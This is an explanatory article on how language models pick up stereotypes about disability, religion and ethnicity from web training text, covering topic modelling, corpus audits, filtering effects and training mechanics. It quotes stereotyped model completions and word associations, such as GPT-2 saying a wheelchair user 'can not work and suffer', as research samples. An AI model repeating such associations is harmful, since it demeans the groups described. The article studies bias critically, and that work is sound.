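# Stereotypical associations that language models learn from internet text, and how topic modelling reveals them

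## What a stereotypical association in a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers feed it an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web, and the program adjusts itself until it predicts the next word well. In the process it learns grammar and facts, as well as which words tend to appear near the names of social groups. Some of those associations are stereotypes. To find out which stereotypes a model has learned, researchers can have it write many sentences about a group and look for recurring themes. One tool for this is topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words by how often they appear together.

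Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, used it on several models that newer systems have long since replaced. Their appendix includes a few of the generated sentences. In one, GPT-2 Large (the second-largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019) continued the opening words "A Christian person who uses a wheelchair" with "is one more person who can not work and suffer."

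The opening words contain nothing about work or suffering, and nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule connecting either to wheelchairs. The connection has to come from the text the model learned from and the way it learned.

### How a model arrives at a sentence

The text that a model learns from is its training corpus, which for GPT-2 was about 40 gigabytes. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns by next-word prediction. It repeatedly takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. If sentences about wheelchair users in the corpus often go on to mention illness or unemployment, words about illness and unemployment become more probable after a mention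 of a wheelchair user. No step tests whether a continuation is fair or true. In *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, the companion article to the 2021 study, Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022) call language models engines of metaphor in the word's literal sense of "carrying across", because they carry associations from old text into new.

The prompt is the text that a user gives the finished model, and the completion is the text that the model adds. To produce a completion, the software draws one token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, adds it to the text and repeats. Magee and colleagues limited each draw to the 50 likeliest tokens, then to those that together carried 95 per cent of the probability, and let each text run to 50 tokens.

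Because of the random draws, one prompt can give a different sentence every time, and the results can be grim, bland or barely coherent. A much smaller model in the same study completed "A person who uses a wheelchair" with a muddled remark about a treadmill. A single sentence is therefore weak evidence about a model, and Magee and colleagues generated 100 for every prompt. Even a batch of 100 is fairly noisy. If a model mentions unemployment in a fifth of its completions for some group, a batch of 100 will usually contain between 12 and 28 that do, so a gap of a few sentences between two groups is little evidence that the model treats them differently.

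Some patterns also show up only across many outputs. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories. All 23 put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries at least twice as often as chance would predict, though a single story about a non-binary painter would be unremarkable.

### Associations, stereotypes and accurate statistics

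An association, in the sense that matters here, is a word, theme or attribute that appears with one group more often than with comparable groups. Le Jeune and colleagues measured it with a ratio called lift. In their set-up the prompt fixes one trait of the main character, *a*, and the model fills in others, such as *b*:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

A lift of 1 means that the first trait makes the second no more or less likely. The study kept the 1,580 pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a test for statistical significance. Many of these pairs are harmless. For example, children in the stories tend to be students.

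A stereotype is more specific. It is a generalisation about a group that people apply to its members whatever they are individually like. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, describe the equivalent in a model as assuming that a person has some characteristic because of the group they belong to. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define stereotyping more narrowly, as language that treats the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and also treats the shared characteristic as a mark of really belonging. The GPT-2 sentence meets most of this definition with the words "one more", which present a particular person as another instance of a familiar type.

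Counting alone cannot show which associations are stereotypes. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, break a stereotype into five parts: the target group, the attribute, the link between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. The first three are easy to identify in the wheelchair sentence. The people who hold the belief are harder to identify because a language model belongs to no social group. The nearest candidates are the people who wrote the relevant parts of the corpus. Context can change whether an association counts as a stereotype. Davani and colleagues point out that describing French kings of the 1600s as white is accurate, and that anti-Black stereotypes rooted in American history are not similarly prevalent in South Asia.

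Whether an association is accurate is also a separate question. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the pairs found in the study reinforced a harmful stereotype, and to say whether the patterns were frequent in the real world. The answers included all four combinations of harmful or not and frequent or not.

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added too often | Models showing it (of 23) | Frequent in reality, by majority vote | Mean harm rating |
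|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Student | 23 | Yes | 1.12 |
| Student | Works in social services | 10 | No | 1.57 |
| In poor health | Disabled | 23 | Yes | 3.67 |
| Widowed | Disabled | 5 | No | 3.71 |

Only about eight people rated each pair, so the decimals are imprecise, and the votes on frequency reflect the raters' beliefs about the world. But the associations a program learns from text can also match real statistics about a group. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) examined word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. Occupations that the embeddings associated more strongly with women generally had a larger share of women workers, and the two changed together over the decades. The same held for the growing share of Asian Americans across occupations.

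### Why repeating a true correlation can still do harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of all adults and 25 per cent of wheelchair users are out of work. The correlation is real, with a lift of 2.5. But a sentence saying that wheelchair users "can not work" is false of the three in four who are not out of work. It may well be false of the rest too, who could be out of work because the office has stairs. The phrase attributes the cause to the person, which the statistic does not establish.

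Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that a language system can do, and *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when a hiring tool marks down wheelchair users. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Nobody loses a job because of the GPT-2 sentence, so any harm it does is representational.

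Blodgett and colleagues, who surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, argue that representational harm matters in its own right, because people use language to pass on beliefs about groups and to justify treating some as lower than others. A correlation can be used this way whether or not it is accurate. A fair number of the surveyed papers treated representational harm as worth attention only because it might lead to allocational harm. About a fifth of all 146 gave allocational harms as a motive, yet only four proposed a way to measure any.

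Corvi and colleagues distinguish stereotyping, which is a system's behaviour, from the harm it causes, which is the entrenchment of a social hierarchy (an arrangement that gives some groups less power, status or opportunity). They hold that the harm happens at the moment the system generates the text. This claim about timing is hard to test, and text that nobody reads presumably entrenches very little. The distinction is still useful, because nearly everything that researchers count in generated text is behaviour. Finding out who is worse off for it, and by how much, takes a different sort of study.

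### The words that name a group

The prompt about the Christian wheelchair user names two groups, but the completion reflects only the disability, not the religion. Other combinations can produce intersectional bias, which is bias against a combination of groups that can't be predicted from the model's treatment of each group alone. For example, a model might write ordinary sentences about blind people and about Hindu women, but unusually bleak ones about blind Hindu women. The term comes from intersectionality, the idea that belonging to several groups can expose a person to forms of prejudice that are not simply the sum of the prejudices against each. The idea grew out of Black feminist thought, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named it in 1989.

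How a prompt names a disability also matters. "Who uses a wheelchair" is person-first language, which names the person before the disability, as in "person with a disability". Identity-first language reverses the order, as in "disabled person". Robertson and colleagues explain that both forms respond to a history of treating disabled people as less than human, person-first language by insisting on personhood and identity-first language by affirming disability as membership of a community. The autism advocate Lydia X. Z. Brown, quoted in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* (Bosman and Thijs, 2023), objects to person-first language on the grounds that anyone who needs the word "person" first to remember that someone is a person did not believe it to begin with.

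Communities, and people within them, differ on whether they prefer person-first or identity-first language. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* cites one study in which 87 per cent of autistic adults preferred identity-first language and a Dutch study in which 68.3 per cent preferred person-first. Some Deaf and autistic people reject the label of disability altogether. In *What Laboratories Can Do to Make Space for People with Disabilities*, Vasquez uses whichever form each interviewee asked for, which is a sensible approach for a journalist. The choice may also affect readers less than the debate suggests. In *Person-First or Identity-First*, Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026) tested 238 people aged 18 to 30 and found that the wording did not change how central a disability seemed to someone's identity.

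An experimenter has nobody to ask which wording to use, and a language model continues whatever wording it gets. Robertson and colleagues describe a dilemma in this choice: the phrase a community prefers may be rare in the corpus, and so less likely to bring out what the model learned from the phrase most writers use. A word can also have a meaning the experimenter didn't intend. When they tried "disabled" without a word for a person after it, the models wrote about computer hard drives and other equipment.

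### How negative a text is, and what it is about

Researchers commonly summarise thousands of generated sentences with a sentiment score, a number from an automatic classifier for how positive or negative a sentence sounds. Magee and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a model as biased when its average score for one group was significantly lower than for another. The classifier is itself a language model with its own faults, and in their early tests it marked some neutral sentences as highly negative.

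Even a perfect classifier would not show what a text is about. Completions for "A blind Muslim man" and "A deaf Hindu man" both had a very low average score of 0.12 in the study, but those averages don't show whether the models had written about illness, poverty or crime. A high score also doesn't mean that a text is free of stereotypes. Corvi and colleagues count flattering stereotypes too, including "inspiration porn", which means portraying disabled people as heroic for living their lives. A completion that admires a wheelchair user's courage in going to the shops would score very well despite containing this stereotype.

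A topic model helps a reader find out what a large number of sentences are about. It returns several lists, each made up of words that tend to occur in the same sentences. The lists have no titles, so a person has to read each one and decide what it is about. For "A blind Muslim man", the lists contained "police", "killed", "arrested" and "mosque". For "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia", one list included "hospital", "surgery", "cancer" and "doctor". These words give a reader a fair but incomplete idea of the sentences behind them, since the same four words could come from stories in which the woman is the surgeon.

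## What web text says about disability, religion and ethnicity

A training corpus is too large for anyone to read, so researchers audit it by counting words. They choose a group label, collect the sentences or pages that contain it, and work out which other words appear there unusually often. This identifies associations that a language model could learn from the corpus, and it can be done before any model is trained.

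The results depend heavily on which text the researchers analyse. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add other material. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 as 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, 22 per cent a separate collection of web pages, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe a corpus that combines 22 sources, including court opinions, film subtitles and computer code. They ran a topic model on each source. In OpenWebText2, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, the themes included US politics, crime, the military and US religion. In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, they labelled all 16 themes "cells", so the word "deaf" presumably appears near very different words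 in the two sources.

### Mental illness in online comments

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) analysed mentions of mental illness in a public dataset of online comments from a competition on detecting toxic language. About 405,000 of the comments have labels showing whether they mention a disability and which type: physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, or other. Mental illness came up in 4,889 comments. Each of the other types came up in fewer than 100, too few to analyse, so the results don't cover wheelchair users, blind people or deaf people.

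Of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness, 1,030 (21 per cent) were labelled toxic, against 8 per cent in the dataset overall. Comparing them with all other comments would therefore have picked up the vocabulary of insults along with anything specific to mental illness. To avoid this, Hutchinson and colleagues built four groups of 3,859 comments each, 15,436 in all. They kept every non-toxic comment that mentions mental illness and repeated toxic ones at random until there were as many. They then drew the same number of toxic and non-toxic comments from those that don't mention it.

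They scored every word and two-word phrase with a log-odds method that the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008. It compares how often a word appears in two sets of text, *A* and *B*. Write $y_w^A$ for the number of times word *w* appears in *A*, and $n^A$ for the total number of words in *A*. The method adds a few imaginary occurrences, $\alpha_w$, to the real ones in each set, and $\alpha_0$ is the total of these over the whole vocabulary. The difference between the two sets is then

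$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{y_w^{A}+\alpha_w}{n^{A}+\alpha_0-y_w^{A}-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}{n^{B}+\alpha_0-y_w^{B}-\alpha_w}$$

and the score divides that difference by an estimate of its random error:

$$z_w=\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{A}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}}}$$

The imaginary occurrences are the prior, which represents how often a researcher would expect the word to appear before looking at either set. Researchers usually base this on how common the word is in a larger body of text. Without the prior, a word that appeared twice in *A* and never in *B* would have an infinite ratio. Scores above 1.96 count as statistically significant.

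In an invented example, each set has 100,000 words, $\alpha_0$ is 10,000, and "shelter" appears 30 times in *A* and 10 times in *B*. The word makes up 0.02 per cent of the two sets together, so its share of the prior is 2. The first formula gives roughly log(32/12), or 0.98. The random error is the square root of 1/32 + 1/12, or 0.34, and the score is 2.9. A rarer word with counts of 3 and 1, and a prior of 0.2, has the same difference of 0.98 but scores only 0.9. A more common word with counts of 300 and 100, and a prior of 20, scores 9.2. So a high score can mean that a word is much more frequent in one set than the other, or that it is common and moderately more frequent in one set.

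Hutchinson and colleagues read through the 100 most over-represented terms and sorted most of them into five categories by hand.

| Category | Highest-scoring terms |
|---|---|
| Names for the condition | mentally ill 23.1, mental illness 22.1, mental health 21.8 |
| Social themes | homeless 12.2, guns 8.4, gun 7.9, drugs 6.2 |
| Treatment | help 9.7, treatment 9.6, care 7.6, medication 6.2 |
| Ways of referring to people | people 9.0, person 7.5 |
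| Services and buildings | hospital 6.3, services 5.3, facility 5.1 |

The social terms mostly concern homelessness, gun violence and drug addiction. "Homeless" scores higher than "treatment", but "treatment" scores higher than "guns", and the scores further down the two lists are fairly close. Commenters who mentioned mental illness therefore seem to have been about as likely to be discussing a social problem as medical care, although Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that the social themes are more strongly associated with mental illness than treatment is.

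The repeated comments also inflate the scores. Each toxic comment about mental illness appears 3.7 times on average, and the formula counts every copy as separate evidence. Since the score grows with the square root of the counts, this could roughly double it at worst. Halving every score would leave "homeless" at 6.1. Even "firearms", one of the lowest-scoring social terms listed, would fall from 4.7 to 2.35, which is still above 1.96. The associations are therefore probably real features of these comments, but the exact scores are unreliable.

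The method can't detect the commenter's opinion. Someone who blames mass shootings on mentally ill people adds to the score for "guns", and so does someone who replies that this is unfair. Some comments about homelessness may be pleas for more housing.

### Disability in the media, and in disabled people's own posts

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, summarise research finding that many portrayals of disability in news and entertainment present it as a problem, a burden or a tragedy. These portrayals fit the medical model, which treats disability as a defect in a person that needs correcting. The social model instead locates disability in the interaction between an impairment and barriers such as inaccessible buildings. A reporter who follows the medical model might cover a wheelchair user's search for a cure, while one who follows the social model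 might cover a railway station with no lift.

The same research covers inspiration porn, the portrayal of disabled people as heroes. Such portrayals objectify the person, leave out the barriers they had to overcome, and set an unrealistic standard for everyone else with the same impairment.

Bombieri and colleagues don't report how common each portrayal is, so it's hard to say how much of a web corpus these portrayals make up. They differ noticeably from the comments in the previous study, where inspiration isn't among the top terms for mental illness. Homelessness and guns, meanwhile, aren't prominent in the research on media portrayals. Some of that difference may come from the type of disability.

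Disabled people write some of the web's text about disability. Bombieri and colleagues collected Reddit posts in which disabled users introduced themselves, and found accounts of considerable difficulty, some very negative in tone or suggestive of depression. Such posts complicate measuring prejudice by sentiment, because someone's description of a week of pain and paperwork lowers the average sentiment score for their group just as a hostile remark does.

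### Religion in mixed text and on the open web

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" among the 40 words most characteristic of Islam. This well-known result describes the model's output and not its corpus, because OpenAI's researchers counted the words in text that GPT-3 wrote, using 800 completions for each prompt of the form "Christians are". Gao and colleagues point out that the paper discusses ethical problems with the model but none with its training data.

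Gao and colleagues counted words in a corpus to find which adjectives and adverbs appear in the same sentence as each of six religious labels more than with the others. The top 15 for "Muslim" include "radical", "bad", "guilty" and "syrian", along with unremarkable words such as "new", "western" and "best". The top words for "atheist" include "rational", "scientific" and "skeptical". Gao and colleagues say the results reflect how people use these terms in pockets of online discourse.

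The lists also contain a fair amount of noise. The top word for "Christian" is "adrian", presumably because Christian is also a first name. The top words for "Buddhist" include "static", "final" and "private", which are keywords in the programming language Java, and The Pile contains 95 GiB of code from GitHub. "Religious" appears at the top of the list for "atheist" because, as Gao and colleagues note, atheists come up in arguments about religion.

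In a sample of ordinary web pages, by contrast, many of the words associated with every religious label except "atheist" come from dating sites. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports an audit of about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large training corpus made from Common Crawl. The audit used TF-IDF, a score that rises when a word is frequent in a document and falls when the word is common across all documents. "Dating" scored 0.212 on pages that mention "Jewish", 0.192 for "Christian", 0.164 for "Muslim", 0.146 for "Hindu" and 0.133 for "Buddhist", but only 0.009 for "atheist". Apart from "muslim" itself, the top words distinguishing "Muslim" from the other labels are "dating", "women", "sex" and "online", and none of the words listed for it concerns violence.

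The audit does not rule out an association between Muslims and violence in web text. A dating page may repeat the same few words in every line, while a news report about an attack uses many different words, so TF-IDF gives more weight to the dating page's words. The audit also counted words anywhere on the same page, whereas Gao and colleagues required them to be in the same sentence. Both results can be correct, because web pages contain a great deal of advertising that mentions religion, and The Pile, which mixes web pages with many other sources, contains enough text about extremism to put "radical" on the list.

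Sentiment audits disagree as well. Across all of The Pile, Gao and colleagues found the most positive words around "Buddhist", followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "atheist" and "Muslim", with "Jew" last. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora that include The Pile, found neutral or slightly positive sentiment around most religious and racial terms. The results probably differ because *What's In My Big Data?* scored whole sentences, while Gao and colleagues scored the words that most often occur near each label. A claim that web text is negative about a religion should therefore state how sentiment was measured, and rankings of groups within one audit are safer to rely on than absolute scores.

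### Ethnic names in C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of Common Crawl from April 2019, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model trained on C4 tended to give flattering answers about Jewish people and unflattering ones about Arab people, so they checked whether the corpus had a similar pattern.

The researchers counted the positive and negative words in every paragraph that contains "Jewish" or "Arab", using a word list they derived from Reddit communities. They then repeated the count on two news sites, The New York Times and Al Jazeera.

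| Text | Positive share near "Jewish" | Positive share near "Arab" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| The New York Times | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

The gap across all of C4 is in the same direction as the model's answers, but its size is uncertain. With two other word lists it shrank to 1.4 and 2.0 points, though its direction stayed the same. Dodge and colleagues consider the Reddit-based list the most reliable. They chose this pair because the model treated the two groups so differently, so other pairs of ethnic names may well show smaller gaps. They say they have not shown that such a pattern in the corpus causes the model's answers.

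The two news sites are perhaps more informative than the total. Al Jazeera has almost no gap, but its text is much more negative around both names, probably because it reports heavily on conflict in the Middle East, and words about war count as negative whoever the reporter sympathises with. The samples are small, though. The figure for "Jewish" in Al Jazeera is based on about 1,600 words, so its margin of error is at least 2.4 points either way, which could hide a modest gap.

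The form of a label also matters. "Jew" had the lowest sentiment of any religious term in The Pile, while "Jewish" scored well in C4. The comparison is loose because the corpora and methods differ, but Gao and colleagues suggest that the low score for "Jew" may reflect the word's history as an insult, which would apply less to "Jewish". Testing only one of the two words could give a misleading impression of how web text treats Jewish people.

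For race, Gao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" on their own usually describe something else. Average sentiment was negative for every group: −0.148 for Black people, −0.114 for white people, −0.028 for Asian people and −0.024 for Hispanic people. They attribute this to crime reports, where writers often use such phrases to describe suspects. The negative scores would then partly reflect when writers mention race, since a reporter has less reason to write "Asian man" in an article about a chemist.

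*What's In My Big Data?* found more negative sentiment around "black" than around other terms in every corpus it tested for this. The words that Gao and colleagues found near phrases for Black people include "unarmed", "criminal", "scary" and "civil". "Unarmed" probably comes largely from reports of police shootings, where it describes the victim, and "civil" from "civil rights". So some of the text behind the negative scores may be about injustice and some is likely to be racist, but the counts don't separate the two.

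### What filters remove, and from whom

Developers usually filter spam, gibberish and offensive material out of web pages before training a model on them. This changes which groups the corpus describes and who describes them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to removing harmful text. More recent reports tend to describe their filtering only vaguely, so outsiders can study its effects mainly on older or unusually open corpora.

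C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. According to Dodge and colleagues, this cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8 per cent) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21 per cent). The larger drop in tokens is roughly what one would expect, since a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

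Much of the discarded text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent of the documents fell into mainly sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Pages that mention sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

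The list also removed some varieties of English far more than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the remaining documents.

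The same percentages imply that African American English was only about 0.11 per cent of the corpus before filtering, so the filter is not the main reason for its tiny share. Either people write very little of it on web pages of this kind, or a model trained on tweets fails to recognise it there. The deletion rates are still a serious problem, because a group's own members are the most likely to write about it as something other than a news topic.

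Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed, using a database of people's gender and origin. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men. Part of the reason is pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters flagged as harmful. The method covers only people with a Wikipedia page, so it can't show how the filters treat text about ordinary people or about groups as a whole.

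Automatic toxicity classifiers removed much less, under 1 per cent of mentions in every group. They may be a particular risk for text about disability, since Hutchinson and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used classifier, rated harmless sentences as more toxic when they mentioned a disability. But with the strict cut-off that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, Perspective API removed only about 0.1 per cent of mentions, so it would remove little harmless or toxic text.

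Another approach is to keep only "high-quality" pages, meaning pages that resemble a trusted source, but this works poorly against harmful text. A filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained to prefer pages resembling Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences and around 90 per cent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. A version that preferred pages resembling OpenWebText kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the harmful ones. Both versions kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, and this kind of filter has no basis for removing a stereotype in well-edited prose.

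Selecting for quality can also replace one set of associations with another. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages from the FineWeb corpus that scored high for educational value. In FineWeb, "woman" tends to appear with "dating", "love" and "police", while in FineWeb-Edu its associations include "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children". *The FineWeb Datasets* also compares how well models trained on each corpus predict other text, using perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity on tweets in African American English was 247 with FineWeb and 575 with FineWeb-Edu. On tweets by white users, it was 99 and 192. The selection therefore made prediction worse for both groups, with a larger increase in perplexity for African American English, where it was already higher.

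## How training on web text produces stereotyped sentences

Training a language model means lowering one number, the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity, the score in the FineWeb comparison, is the same quantity on a different scale. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. No model can do this, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

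Suppose that after some context $c$ the corpus continues with word $w$ in a share $q(w\mid c)$ of cases. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_w q(w\mid c)\log p(w\mid c)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy, depends only on how varied the corpus is, so training can't reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the corpus, and is zero only when the two are identical. Training therefore moves the model towards the corpus's shares, whether those reflect grammar, facts or prejudice.

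### A toy example

In an invented corpus, "A Muslim man was" and "A Buddhist man was" each appear 200 times. The next word is "arrested" 24 times after the first phrase (12 per cent) and 6 times after the second (3 per cent). The table gives the average loss of three possible models on predicting whether the next word is "arrested".

| Model | "Arrested" after the Muslim label | "Arrested" after the Buddhist label | Average loss |
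|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 12% | 3% | 0.251 |
| Treats both groups alike | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.266 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 20% | 1% | 0.269 |

The model that matches the corpus has a lower loss than either the one that treats both groups alike or the one that exaggerates the difference between them. Next-word training on its own would therefore move either of those models closer to the corpus. If a finished model does exaggerate, the cause is probably something else, such as imperfect training or the way the software picks words.

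With 100 completions per prompt, the model that matches the corpus would produce "arrested" about 12 times for the Muslim label and 3 times for the Buddhist one. In most batches, the word would appear between 6 and 18 times for the Muslim label and between 0 and 6 times for the Buddhist one. About one Buddhist batch in twenty would not contain it.

The example is too simple because most contexts longer than a few words appear in a corpus once or never, so the model can't just match how often each continuation follows them. "A blind Muslim man was", for instance, may not occur at all. The model has to rely on what it learned from similar contexts, so its predictions depend heavily on which contexts count as similar.

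### How a label can bring in a genre

Older word embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe, gave each word one fixed position, so "blind" had the same position in "blind date" as in "a blind man". Researchers could look for bias by checking which words lay close to the name of a group. GPT-2 and its successors use the transformer design, which computes a new position for a word each time it appears, based on the text before it. Robertson and colleagues describe this as a change from linking individual words directly to linking them through the sentence.

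A model can respond to the form of a prompt as well as to its words. "A Muslim man", with no name and no text before it, resembles the opening of a crime report. If the model has learned that texts with this kind of opening usually go on to mention police and courts, words such as "police" and "court" become more probable. Once one of them appears, the others become even more probable. The rest of the sentence then follows the genre, including its usual subject matter.

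Some completions in the 2021 study do read like this. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, continued "A blind Christian woman" with "has lost a High Court bid to legally recognise her gay son". The event makes little sense, but the sentence has the form of a news report.

Magee and colleagues use genre mainly to explain the results for gender. They suggest that "man" and "woman" are tied to news reports, while longer labels such as "transgender person" are tied to activist, academic or encyclopaedic writing. For "Muslim", they point to bias in the training data, because the opening "Once upon a time" changed the ranking of the gender labels but "Muslim" still had the lowest score of any religion. The two explanations are compatible, since crime reports about Muslim men are part of the training data. Both are proposals that the study didn't check against the training text.

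Researchers can test the genre explanation by searching The Pile, the training data for GPT-Neo, the other family of models in the study. If the explanation is right, texts in The Pile that open with "A Muslim man" should be crime reports more often than texts that open with "A Buddhist man", and mentions of Muslim men in the middle of a text should be about crime less often than mentions at the start.

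### Comparing corpus counts with model output

Robertson and colleagues say that the models internalised stereotypes from the media. Their evidence is correlational: the generated themes resemble familiar media themes. Those themes could also come from a pattern in the text that a researcher hasn't considered, or partly from the model's design.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared the associations between diseases and demographic groups in a corpus with those in models trained on it. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear in The Pile within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then measured the probability that Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile, assigned to sentences saying that patients with a disease are usually from a given group. This gave them one ranking of the groups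 for each disease from the corpus and another from each model.

To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau. For $n$ groups, it takes every pair of groups and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Six groups form 15 pairs, so agreement on 12 pairs gives 0.6.

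For the 15 diseases that Chen and colleagues could check, the models' rankings had almost no relation to how common each disease is in each group in the United States. The rankings were usually closer to the corpus, especially for gender, but still did not match it well. The Pile mentions white people most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, and Chen and colleagues describe the agreement on the top racial or ethnic group as generally poor. The models and the corpus both ranked Pacific Islanders last, but the models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, whereas the corpus ranked Indigenous people there for 86 of them. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues say that the models' output aligns with the corpus, a stronger claim than these results support.

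Part of the mismatch probably comes from the counting. Software that could tell "white" as a race from "white blood cells" was too slow for a corpus of this size, so the totals include both. More fundamentally, the argument from the loss implies a match only within the same context. A mention of white people 200 tokens away from the name of a disease barely helps predict which word follows "patients are usually". The poor match is therefore weak evidence against the mechanism, but it is good evidence that simple co-occurrence counts do not reliably predict what a model will write.

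Another approach is to compare models trained on different corpora. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) did this with a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and two general web corpora, using a test about prescribing opioids. Models trained on the healthcare corpus overprescribed for patients described as American Indian or Middle Eastern and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on web text showed a different pattern. The results also varied with model design, so the corpus probably does not fully explain them.

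### Searching the training text

Anyone can now search the full training text of a few models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the training text of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace takes a model's response and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It relies on a search engine called infini-gram, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. All copies of a phrase then sit next to each other, so the software can find and count them quickly. OLMoTrace keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, favouring long stretches with rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.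 Tracing a response of average length takes about four and a half seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the response. This limitation is serious for stereotypes, because a model that writes that a Muslim man was arrested may have learned the association from thousands of differently worded articles. OLMoTrace doesn't retrieve documents that make the same point in other words, and readers can learn little about them from ten exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with code. After the researchers renamed the variables in a program, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method.

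Infini-gram is probably more useful here for counting than for tracing. Dividing the count of "A Muslim man was arrested" by the count of "A Muslim man was" gives $q$ from the toy example, in the right context. A researcher could compare this with the model's probability for "arrested". The result would still be a correlation, but a much more relevant one than a count of words 250 tokens apart.

### Changing the training text

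The strongest evidence comes from experiments that edit the training data, train on it again and see whether the model changes. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose developers publish versions of the model saved during training. They tested for gender bias with 783 pairs of sentences, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," in which the model has to identify who the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences where the pronoun fits the profession's stereotype and sentences where it doesn't.

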